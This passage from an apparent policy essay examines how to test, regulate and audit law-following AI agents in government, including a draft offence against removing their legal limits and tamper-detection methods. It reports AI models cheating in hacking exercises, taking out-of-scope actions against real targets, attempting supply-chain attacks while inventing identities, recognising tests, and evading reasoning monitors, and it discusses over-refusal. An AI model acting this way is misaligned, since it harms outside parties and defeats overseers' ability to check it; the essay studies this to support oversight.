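Okamoto and colleagues also found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. Results may differ between a procurement chatbot and a tax agent, but the finding suggests that an agency should test a model in the role it will have.

### Agents that exceed their authority

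The most detailed recent figures come from cybersecurity exercises in which an agent is allowed to attack only one system. In July 2026, AISI reported how often models had cheated in these exercises, for instance by taking prohibited actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs.

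In another set of AISI's exercises, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Compliance tests carry a similar risk, because an examiner who connected an untested agent to the live tax database could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

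AISI then built a simulation to study this behaviour safely. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's models would try a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the target uses, without anyone suggesting it. The researchers gave the models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Another AI model simulated the surrounding computers and people.

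Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra tried to insert malicious code into an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. Astra also invented identities to deceive the project's developers. The researchers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and they think the filters would probably have stopped much of it. The figures therefore describe the behavior of the models themselves, not of the product that customers use.

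An agency that scored agents on whether they ask before acting would have preferred GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra attacked more often. In the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while Sol never asked. Astra always received an automatic message to continue using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as approval.

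OpenAI's own test produced the opposite ranking. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The table compares the three tests.

| Model | Cheated in AISI's exercises | Tried to insert malicious code in AISI's simulation | Exceeded its target in OpenAI's test |
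|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 29% | 0% |

Both rankings could be correct for the situations tested. Small differences in wording matter a great deal. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," GPT-6 Astra's rate in the ten scenarios most prone to attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Whoever chooses the scenarios for a pre-deployment gate may therefore also determine which model passes.

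### How much does a clean record prove?

If the tax agency's agent passes every test, the examiners can calculate how high its failure rate might still be, but they cannot conclude that it will never fail.

Let p be the chance that the agent fails a single test, and suppose that the tests are independent, so that one result does not affect another. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

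(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the "rule of three", means that after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If an agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the agent then carries out 10 million tasks of the same kind, the result is consistent with up to 10,000 unlawful acts. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The examiners would need 3 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to 10 unlawful acts in 10 million tasks.

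The bound applies only to the kind of task that the examiners tested. If the 3,000 tests were all unlawful orders, the 0.1% is a share of unlawful orders, which are presumably rare. An agency whose officials gave 1,000 such orders a year would then expect the agent to obey at most one, which is far better than 10,000 unlawful acts. But those tests would not measure how often the agent would break the law on its own initiative during ordinary work.

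Repeating a scenario also adds less evidence than testing a new one. An agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again, so 600 scenarios run five times each are not 3,000 independent tests. In the worst case, they provide only as much evidence as 600 tests, and the bound rises to 0.5%.

Large tests are possible. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in one simulation for GPT-6 Astra. If that many independent tests produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.006%, or roughly 560 failures in 10 million tasks. But the company cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

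### Why test results may not carry over to real work

The calculation assumes that the examiners draw their cases at random from the work the agent will do, but a dishonest official chooses his requests deliberately. If the agent refuses, he can rephrase the order, invent a reason or split the task into harmless-looking parts. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, he would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 700 independent attempts, and software could make those attempts for him. The examiners therefore need people who try to trick the agent, as well as a sample of normal requests.

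The agent may also just pretend to comply, as Hernandez Delgado warns. AISI calls it "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour as a result.

The problem is more serious with recent models. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. GPT-6 Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true difference may be larger. Apollo Research, an independent company that tested GPT-6 Astra early, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

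A model that notices it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Souly and colleagues think GPT-6 Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it had noticed signs of a simulation, in which an attack would harm nobody. Reading a model's written reasoning can help examiners judge whether this happened, but that method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though this finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI had told the models to try.

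A compliance test also needs an answer key, and lawyers disagree about cases such as the air campaign under the War Powers Resolution. The examiners could leave such cases out, but then a high score would not show how the AI handles the orders on which a President and Congress are most likely to clash. They would also have to revise the key whenever a legislature or a court changed the law.

### Refusing too much

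If a test contains only unlawful orders, an agent could pass it by refusing everything. Examiners therefore also need to measure how often the agent refuses lawful work, and Hernandez Delgado recommends tracking this over-refusal alongside compliance.

Even a low rate of over-refusal can cause trouble because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose the tax agency's AI agent receives a million requests a year, of which 100 are unlawful. If it refuses all 100 but also 1% of the lawful requests, it will wrongly refuse about 10,000 requests from revenue officers and other staff. Roughly 99 of every 100 refusals would be mistakes. Staff would learn to treat a refusal as a malfunction, and an official who asked for the filter to be switched off would sound reasonable.

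The two scores trade off against each other. A legislature that set only a minimum for compliance would push vendors towards agents that refuse too much, while an agency in a hurry would prefer agents that refuse too little. The right balance depends on the agent's role, because a mistaken refusal can do far more harm in combat than in a tax office.

### What defenders of testing reply

Supporters of a gate can accept most of these criticisms. Failing the test is strong evidence that an agent is unsafe, even though passing is only weak evidence that it is safe. An agent that opened the critics' files during a test, when it had every reason to behave well, should not have access to real files. A gate that stopped only such agents would still be better than letting the agency install any agent it chose.

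Developers can also use tests to learn what to repair. AISI prevented most of the attacks in those scenarios just by adding a sentence about scope. Examiners can make tests harder for an AI to recognise. AISI has built a tool for this purpose that simulates realistic working conditions, and it based its supply-chain scenarios on real incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI thinks it can scale these methods up substantially but regards finding entirely new kinds of failure as an unsolved problem.

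Delay is a more practical objection. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the risk of slowing the government's adoption of AI may be the most significant argument against their proposal, and they leave the solution to later work. New models arrive quickly. By early December 2026, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model in its September simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An agency that had spent months certifying the older model would have to start again or keep using an outdated one. Requiring certification only for a few dangerous roles would reduce the delay, and so would testing only the behaviour that matters in each role.

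An agency can also avoid relying on samples for its most important rules. Kolt and colleagues distinguish assurance based on probability from formal guarantees, which are closer to mathematical proof. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model understands section 6103. But an engineer may be able to prove that a short filter program never releases a return without a valid case number, whatever the model does, if the agent has no other route to the database. The proof would cover only that narrow point and would hold until someone changed the filter.

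## Could a law forbid removing an AI's legal limits?

Certification protects the critics' tax returns only until someone removes the AI agent's legal limits, and no federal statute clearly makes removing them illegal. In the European Union, the AI Act would at most give the tax agency a provider's duties. Congress could go further and make the removal itself an offence, as it has for disabling a truck's pollution controls.

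### What O'Keefe and colleagues propose

O'Keefe and colleagues list four activities a law could regulate: developing, possessing, deploying and using an AI agent that is not law-following. They do not propose a ban on removing legal limits as such. The standard could differ for each activity. A developer might owe only reasonable care, while whoever deployed the agent might be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Knowingly possessing or using such an agent could also be a violation. They suggest possession could mean holding the model's weights.

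The duties on possession and use could apply to the tax agency after it removed the model's legal limits. If the agency fine-tuned its own copy of the model to obey unlawful orders, it would possess and use an agent that was not law-following. It is less clear whether the duties would apply if a technician only switched off a filter, because the model itself would be unchanged. A ban on removal would avoid that question. It would also concern a specific act at a specific time, which is easier to trace to a person than a model's general tendency to obey.

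Besides the right to sue the government, O'Keefe and colleagues consider punitive damages against developers who recklessly fail to make their agents law-following, and civil penalties for violations that harm nobody.

They would also deny legal effect to some of what an AI henchman does. For example, a person could cancel a bad contract that an AI henchman had induced them to sign, just as people can usually cancel contracts they signed because of a fraudulent statement. Congress could apply this idea to removal by letting taxpayers cancel any audit or penalty that relied on an agent without its required limits. Taxpayers' lawyers would then have a reason to ask about those limits. But some tax evaders would escape penalties they deserved.

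Another tool is a chip that runs an AI agent only if a public or private body has certified the agent as law-following. Apple similarly controls which apps people can install on an iPhone. The certifier could sign the approved weights with a cryptographic key, and the chip could check the signature before loading them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the signature would no longer match and the chip would not run the altered model. Congress could require agencies to use only these chips.

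Such chips would prevent some removals instead of punishing them afterwards. But a technician could still rewrite the system prompt or switch off a filter unless the certificate covered those too. And if an office under the President controlled the signing key, he could order it to certify the altered model.

### Four laws against disabling a safeguard

Congress has banned interference with several other safeguards. Section 7522 of title 42, part of the Clean Air Act, forbids anyone to knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls after its sale. It also forbids causing someone else to do so, and selling parts that mainly serve to defeat the controls. Until 1990, the ban on removal after sale applied only to businesses such as manufacturers, dealers, repair shops and fleet operators, so private owners could remove the controls. An AI law that applied only to vendors would similarly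 let agencies remove an AI's legal limits themselves.

Section 32703 of title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids resetting or disconnecting a car's odometer to change the mileage it shows. Section 1201 of title 17 forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Section 2071 of title 18, which appears in the National Archives' *Concealment, Removal, or Mutilation of Records*, punishes anyone who wilfully and unlawfully conceals or destroys federal records.

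| Safeguard | State of mind | Main exceptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission controls | Knowing removal, once the vehicle has been sold | Repair; exemptions for new vehicles, including for research and national security | Civil penalties |
| Odometers | Intending to change the mileage | Repair, with a notice if the mileage cannot stay the same | Civil penalties; up to three years in prison if knowing and wilful; private suits over fraud |
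| Copy protection | None stated for bypassing; wilful and for gain if a crime | Some research and security testing; lawfully authorised government work | Private suits; up to five years in prison for a first crime |
| Federal records | Wilful, with knowledge that the act is illegal | None listed | Up to three years in prison; a custodian also loses office |

None of these laws would reliably cover the removal of an AI's legal limits. A model's refusal to open a tax return does not control access to a copyrighted work. A technician who overwrote a system prompt might break the records law, but he could avoid that by saving a copy first.

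The laws differ most in what the offender must know. A mechanic who deliberately removes a truck's emission controls breaks the Clean Air Act even if he has never heard of it. For federal records, the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1663* explains that the defendant must know he is violating the law. Under that standard, an official who had persuaded a government lawyer to approve removing an AI's legal limits could say he believed it was legal. The odometer law is a better model because it requires proof that someone meant to change the mileage, but not that he planned to cheat a buyer. An AI law could similarly require proof that the official meant the agent to stop refusing, whatever his reason.

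All safeguards need maintenance, so a law against removing them needs exceptions. The Clean Air Act allows a mechanic to remove an emissions control device for repair if it works properly afterwards. If an odometer can't keep its reading after a repair, the repairer must set the odometer to zero, and the owner must attach a notice to the door frame with the old mileage and the date. A law could similarly require an agency that suspends an AI's limits during maintenance to leave a record that auditors would find.

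The copyright law has an exception that would be dangerous here. It permits "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, information security, or intelligence activity" by federal, state or local officials and their contractors. This makes sense in copyright, since police may need to get past the encryption on a suspect's files. But in a law aimed at officials, it would encourage the tax official to call his search an investigation. The exception wouldn't cover his search, because nobody had lawfully authorised it, but his lawyers could shift the case to a dispute over authorisation. The Clean Air Act's approach is safer. It lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt new vehicles for national security and set conditions, so others can examine a specific decision.

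Penalties must also fit the people the law is meant to deter. Bypassing copy protection is a crime only if done for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a similar AI law would not cover an official who acted from political loyalty. The records law has a more suitable penalty. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Concealment, removal, or mutilation generally*, a custodian who destroys records forfeits his office and may not hold another federal one.

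### A draft offence

The table below illustrates how Congress could define the offence. It does not come from any bill or published proposal.

| Element | Draft |
|---|---|
| Who | Any federal officer, employee or contractor, including anyone who orders or causes the change |
| Which system | An AI agent that a federal agency uses to search confidential records, investigate or prosecute people, detain them or use force |
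| Which limits | Those that the statute requires for that role, whether they are in the weights, the system prompt or a filter |
| Which change | Removing, disabling, bypassing or materially weakening a required limit, so that the agent will carry out unlawful tasks it would have refused |
| State of mind | Knowing that the change will have this effect, whatever the motive |
| Exceptions | Testing a copy that has no access to real records or equipment; repair, if the limit works again before the agent returns to service; correcting wrongful refusals, with written reasons, outside approval and a new test |
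| Sanction | A civil penalty and dismissal; up to five years in prison if the person meant the agent to carry out an unlawful task |

The draft needs to define "unlawful task" because existing law does not bind AI agents, as O'Keefe explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025). The definition could cover any task, such as opening the critics' returns, that would break a listed law if an employee with the same information did it.

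The phrase "materially weakening" is needed because almost any fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour slightly. A statute could set a test for which changes are material. If the certified agent obeyed none of 3,000 unlawful test orders and the altered version obeyed 60, the change would clearly be material. If the altered version obeyed only one, examiners would need more tests to tell whether the fine-tuning was the cause.

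The statute also has to specify the required limits itself. If the offence covered only the limits an agency chose to register, a cautious agency would register as few as possible, so that its staff could change the rest without breaking the law.

The exception for wrongful refusals is the easiest to abuse. Most of an agent's refusals may be mistakes, so a dishonest official can nearly always point to a real problem. The correction should therefore fix only the mistake. If the tax agency's filter rejects valid case numbers in an old format, a technician can add that format. Switching off the filter would also solve the problem, but it would let through requests with no case.

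### The draft and the tax official

Suppose the official asks a technician to switch off the case-number filter for the weekend, saying it slows down his staff. The agent searches confidential records, so the draft covers it. If the technician complies, the official has caused the removal of a required limit. Because the official knows that the agent will now open returns without a case, he faces a civil penalty and dismissal whatever his motive.

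If his emails show that he wanted his critics' returns, he has also committed the crime, even if a colleague restores the filter before the agent opens any files. Under existing tax statutes, prosecutors would generally have to prove that someone had inspected or disclosed a return, or had agreed to do so.

The draft would also give the technician a clearer right to refuse. If he obeyed without seeing any approval, he could face a civil penalty himself. Congress should add a defence for staff who reasonably rely on an approval that turns out to be forged.

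The draft would not apply if the official left the filter on and invented twelve case numbers, because he would not have removed a limit. He would still be breaking the tax laws.

The offence could also deter honest staff from useful work. Technicians update prompts and filters all the time, and some might postpone repairs for fear of an investigation. Requiring knowledge and reserving prison for people who intend an unlawful task would reduce this fear. So would restricting the offence to AI in dangerous roles, since a mistake in a national park's chatbot doesn't justify a federal investigation.

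### Buying a different model instead

The official could also replace the agent, in which case nobody at the agency would have removed any limits. The agency might buy a model that never had those limits, go back to an older version, or download a model that somebody outside the government had already altered.

The Clean Air Act deals with the equivalent problem by also forbidding manufacturers to sell new vehicles without a certificate of conformity. Otherwise, a manufacturer could sell trucks without emission controls and not violate the ban on removing them. A ban on removing an AI's limits likewise has to be combined with the pre-deployment gate, so that any replacement must pass the same test before it can do the same job. Without the ban, an agent could pass the test and the agency could remove its limits the next day.

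The certification requirement should depend on the job the AI does, not on what the agency calls it. Otherwise an official could have an ordinary office chatbot read tax returns and claim that the chatbot was not an investigative agent. The tax database could enforce the rule by releasing files only to certified agents and to people with their own access. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly propose that government AI agents refuse to deal with other agents that are not verifiably law-following.

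If the official then gave up on AI and asked a clerk to open the files, the law would have achieved much of its purpose, because the clerk could refuse the order, report it or go to prison for obeying it.

Congress could also forbid vendors to sell agencies models or services designed mainly to remove required limits, modeling the rule on the ban on parts that defeat emission controls. Ordinary fine-tuning software has many other uses, so it would stay legal. A ban on publishing altered models would reach much further, affecting researchers and private users, and would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

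### When the executive does not enforce the law

A President can weaken a ban on tampering without repealing it, because federal prosecutors answer to him. This happened recently with the Clean Air Act. The Act's penalties for removing emission controls are civil, so prosecutors had used a separate criminal provision on tampering with a "monitoring device", arguing that it covered a truck's onboard diagnostic system. In January 2026, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered them to drop all such cases on the theory that only civil penalties applied. The order could affect more than a dozen pending prosecutions and more than 20 investigations. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) calls the decision an "about-face" after years of prosecutions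 for identical conduct.

Some of what followed will bind later administrations. *Court drops federal charges against Matt's HD*, in The Trucker, reports that a court dismissed the charges against a Pennsylvania repair business "with prejudice", which means the government cannot bring them again. The law firm Sidley (2026) says it obtained an early end to probation and relief from unpaid criminal fines for another company, and that nobody opposed the request. President Trump pardoned a diesel mechanic in November 2025 and nine more people with Clean Air Act convictions in July 2026, according to *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026).

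The Justice Department said it wanted consistent prosecution and better use of its resources, and it still brings civil cases when it considers them appropriate. Its legal theory may also be right. An AI statute could avoid that dispute by attaching the criminal penalty directly to the removal, but the general problem would remain and would probably be worse for AI. The emissions defendants were private mechanics and companies. A President would have a much stronger reason to protect staff who had removed an AI agent's legal limits on his orders.

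The President would be hard to prosecute. Under *Trump v. United States*, he has at least presumptive immunity for his official acts, and an order to an agency about its AI would normally be one. His subordinates don't share that immunity, but he can pardon them for federal crimes. A technician might therefore agree to remove the AI's legal limits if he trusted the President to pardon him.

Secrecy would also weaken enforcement. If the agent worked on a classified network, few of the people who knew its legal limits had been removed would be allowed to discuss it. In a lawsuit, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

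### Objections under Article II

Article II of the Constitution gives the President the executive power and requires him to take care that officials faithfully execute the laws. He could argue that Congress therefore may not punish an official for altering an AI agent to follow the President's interpretation of the law. This objection is stronger against a ban on removing an agent's legal limits than against a rule that the agent must refuse illegal orders, because the ban could send someone to prison for carrying out the President's instructions.

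Supporters of a ban can cite *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but the President's instructions also covered ships coming from them. Captain George Little followed the instructions and seized a ship that had left a French port. The Supreme Court held him liable for damages, because the instructions could not make lawful what Congress had not authorised. In *Youngstown* (1952), which ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

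Congress also decides what many officials must do, what equipment they may buy and which records they must keep. The draft offence is a rule of this kind, and it leaves the President other ways to act on his interpretation. He could have people do the task, or ask for a correction if he thought the agent was misreading the law. But the objection will grow stronger as agencies rely more on AI and keep fewer people who could do the work.

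The President's strongest argument against such a law concerns war, because the Constitution makes him commander in chief. If a faulty limit stopped an air defence system from firing at incoming missiles, a commander could not wait for outside approval. Congress could let commanders suspend a limit for a day or two and require them to notify Congress. But President Palmer's order to kill her opponent would have been carried out in less time than that, so this emergency power should not cover attacks on people in the United States.

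Choosing who approves corrections raises another constitutional problem. A congressional committee could receive notice of a change but could not veto it, because the Supreme Court struck down a legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An official under the President could approve changes, but the President could pressure that official. Judges are more independent, and they already approve search warrants and wiretaps in advance. But they would need technical advice, and a court might decide that supervising an agency's software is not a judge's job.

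### Enforcement outside the Justice Department

Inspectors general can demand documents from their agencies, question staff and report to Congress without a prosecutor's help. The President can, however, dismiss them. A federal judge found that the dismissals of January 2025 violated the law, which requires 30 days' notice to Congress, but did not reinstate the inspectors. Congress would therefore be wise to have agencies send records of any removal of an AI's legal limits to one of its committees or the Government Accountability Office, as well as to inspectors general.

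Congress also controls federal spending, so it could forbid the tax agency to spend any funds on an AI agent that lacked its required limits. Officials who spend money that Congress has not made available violate the Antideficiency Act, and their agency must report the violation to the President and Congress.

These conditions have not always worked. In 2014 the Defense Department transferred five detainees from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier, without giving the 30 days' notice that Congress required. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the department had violated the notice requirement and the Antideficiency Act, but no official was prosecuted. Congress could still cut the agency's budget the following year, although it might hesitate to punish taxpayers for one official's decision.

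Binding vendors could be more useful, because they are outside the executive branch. A statute could forbid a vendor to remove required limits at an agency's request and require the vendor to report the request to Congress. This would override contract terms like the one Google reportedly accepted on adjusting its safety settings. A vendor could still fear losing business, so the statute would have to protect it from retaliation. The statute would also do little good once an agency ran its own copy of the model, unless the weights worked only on certified chips.

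Private lawsuits are the best answer to pardons, because a pardon does not cancel a debt to a victim. They have also worked against tampering. A group of doctors in Utah sued the stars of the American television show *Diesel Brothers* under the Clean Air Act for removing emission controls and selling parts that defeat them. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the stars to pay about $850,000. An appeals court upheld much of the decision in 2021 but told the judge to reconsider the penalty.

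Congress would have to clearly allow suits for damages against the tax agency, because the government is otherwise immune. Even when a statute gives plaintiffs a right to sue, they must have suffered a concrete harm, as the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). Someone who merely feared a search would probably fail. A critic would have a much stronger claim if an altered agent had opened their tax return, since courts have long treated prying into private affairs as a wrong.

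The tax law sets a minimum award of $1,000 for each unauthorised inspection, so victims don't have to prove a financial loss. Congress could set a higher minimum for cases where someone had first removed the agent's limits. It could also let the vendor sue, because a company that hosts the model might notice a change that the twelve critics would never hear about.

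## How could the removal be detected?

A law against removing an AI agent's legal limits deters nobody unless someone can detect the removal. O'Keefe and colleagues expect lawless behaviour to be difficult or costly to detect once an agent is in use, especially as agents become better at deception. Suppose the tax official has had the case-number filter switched off or the model fine-tuned to obey him. An investigator could look for the change in the software, the agent's behaviour or the records, and could ask the people who made the change.

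Many of the tools for detecting a removal already exist. Software companies publish codes for checking that a download is genuine, agencies keep access logs, and employees can report wrongdoing to an inspector general. Some AI chips can also produce signed evidence of the software they are running, but systems that link such evidence to a model's audit results exist only as prototypes. Neither OMB's rules nor GSA's contract clause requires an agency to prove to outsiders that its AI agent still has its legal limits.

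### Is it still the approved model?

A model's name is weak evidence of what is running. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that did not statistically match those from the developer's reference weights.

Developers also keep a model's name the same when they change the model openly. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) recall in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, but the name never changed, so people who had tested the model earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

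OpenAI has offered a more precise identifier, a code returned with each answer to show which configuration produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same request to six model names. Even the most stable name returned 37 different codes, the most common of which appeared in only 19% of its answers. The code may change with the hardware and supporting software as well as with the model, so an inspector who treated every new code as a sign of tampering would raise constant false alarms.

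A hash of the weights is much more reliable. It is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly produces a different code. An examiner could record the hash when the tax agency's model passes its pre-deployment test and calculate it again a month later. If the two codes match, the file still contains the weights that passed.

If the hashes differ, someone has changed the weights, but the examiner cannot tell from the hashes whether that person repaired a fault or trained the model to obey unlawful orders. A matching hash does not rule out changes outside the weights, because switching off the filter, as the official ordered, would leave the hash unchanged.

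The agency therefore also needs signed records of the agent's settings. It could keep the system prompt, filter rules and database permissions in one file, and have someone outside the official's chain of command digitally sign each version they approve. Anyone with the matching public key could check who signed the file and whether it had been altered since. A filter setting without a valid signature would be evidence of an unapproved change. However, a valid signature doesn't prove that the agent will refuse unlawful orders.

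Hashes are also useful when the settings are secret. The agency could send the hash of each new version to an outside body without revealing anything about the system prompt. If a dispute arose later, a judge could order the agency to produce the file and could then check that its hash matched the one sent earlier.

### Evidence from the hardware

An inspector who checks a file still has to know that the agent is using it. Attestation addresses this problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how it could work for a public body that uses AI to assess grant applications. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's own operating system. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a hash of it. The processor signs a report containing that hash, using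 a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The inspector then compares the report with a list of approved versions.

The report can also cover the settings. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed record that ties an output to the weights, inputs and system prompt that produced it. If there were such a record for each file the tax agent opened, an inspector could tell which instructions the agent was running under at the time.

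Vendors usually refuse to show their weights to outsiders, but an inspector would not need to see them. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the program that runs the model is open source, so the inspector can check that it calculates the hash of the weights correctly. The hardware attests that this program is the one running. A separate certificate records how the weights with that hash scored on a test, such as one for resistance to malicious instructions. It could also record how often the model refused unlawful orders.

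Attestation shows only what the hardware measures, so the agency would have to include the filter and the database permissions in the measurements, as well as the model. The inspector must also trust the manufacturer and have an up-to-date list of approved versions. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation does not protect against an operator who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. The agency should therefore not be the only body that receives and checks the attestation reports.

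Another obstacle is the resources these audits need. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran slowly because its secure hardware could not use AI chips. The paper estimates that a version with suitable chips might still need about five times the usual resources for an audit, which could be acceptable for an occasional audit of a tax agent. Several recent NVIDIA chips support attestation, but Ristea and Mavroudis say systems for managing the keys at commercial scale do not yet exist for AI.

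### Repeating the agent's work

An inspector with a copy of the approved model can also repeat some of the agent's work. If the log contains the official's request for his critics' returns, the inspector can give the approved model the same request and see whether it refuses.

Detection is difficult because a model can give different answers to the same request for innocent reasons, such as a change of chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that its method predicted a model's exact output on several generations of NVIDIA chips. The operator has to report details such as the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the computer processed together. The model's output then either matches the prediction or fails the check, and the operator can no longer blame a mismatch on random variation.

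*DiFR* (2025) allows for some variation. It compares each token, or piece of a word, with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced from the same random starting number. The method almost perfectly distinguished the original model from a heavily compressed version within 300 tokens, roughly a page of text. This result is encouraging, but it does not show how well the method would detect the official's fine-tuning, because compressing a model is a different change from teaching it to obey unlawful orders.

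Both methods depend on honest records of the requests. The inspector would also need permission to read them, which in the tax example means access to confidential returns.

### Judging a model by its answers

Customers who see only a model's answers can sometimes tell that the model has changed. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the examiner runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that copy would be to give each answer from the service under test. An honest operator's choice of settings tends to shift these measurements together, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the individual outliers that a different model produces.

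In a test on 26 honest services that offered one of two open models, the method used 200 requests and wrongly flagged no service more than 7% of the time. In simulations where a dishonest operator answered one request in ten with another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but almost never in the worst setting. The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents.

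A tax inspector could use such a test to detect, with few resources, that someone had replaced the model. The test is less suited to finding a rewritten system prompt, because the researchers deliberately treat differences in the operator's system prompt as legitimate. The inspector also needs the weights of the approved model, which the vendor of a proprietary model may not provide.

### Surprise tests with unlawful requests

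An examiner can test for removal without looking for changes to the software, by asking the agent to do something unlawful and seeing whether it refuses. This works equally well whether the cause is altered weights, a new system prompt or a missing filter. At the tax agency, the examiner could add invented taxpayers to the database and request their returns without a case number. No real taxpayer would lose privacy if the agent complied.

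Even an approved agent may occasionally fail. Suppose it wrongly complies with 1% of such requests, while an agent whose limits someone has removed complies with 10%. The examiner sends 100 requests and raises the alarm if the agent complies with five or more. If the requests are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

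where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 100. The examiner raises no alarm if there are between zero and four failures, so those are the probabilities to add up.

| Failures in 100 tests | Approved agent (p = 0.01) | Altered agent (p = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 37.0% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| No alarm (total) | 99.7% | 2.4% |
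| Alarm (five or more) | 0.3% | 97.6% |

The test therefore detects about 98% of altered agents and wrongly flags about 0.3% of approved ones. Setting the alarm at three failures would detect 99.8% of altered agents but wrongly flag about 8% of approved ones.

One failed test does not prove tampering. If the government tested 1,000 agents and someone had altered two of them, the examiners would probably catch both but would also flag about three unaltered agents. They could test each flagged agent again with new requests, because an unaltered agent would fail both rounds only about once in 85,000 times. They could then check hashes and settings to find out what had changed.

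Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the altered agent complied with 3% of unlawful requests instead of 10%, 100 tests would catch it only 18% of the time. The examiner would need about 1,000 tests, with an alarm at 20 failures, to match the original accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that adversarial tests cover only known patterns of misuse and cannot confirm that the model in use is the expected one. Surprise tests therefore work well alongside hashes and attestation, which confirm the model's identity but don't show how the agent behaves.

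GSA's clause already lets the US government run automated assessments of a language model for safety and for "other factors determined by the Government," according to FedScoop. An agency could use that power to test whether the model refuses unlawful requests, but the clause doesn't require such tests, and an agency whose leaders had ordered the removal would be unlikely to run them.

### What Volkswagen's cars did on the road

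Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised an official emissions test and reduced them during ordinary driving. The cars passed for years because regulators tested them in a laboratory, following a standard procedure that manufacturers knew in advance.

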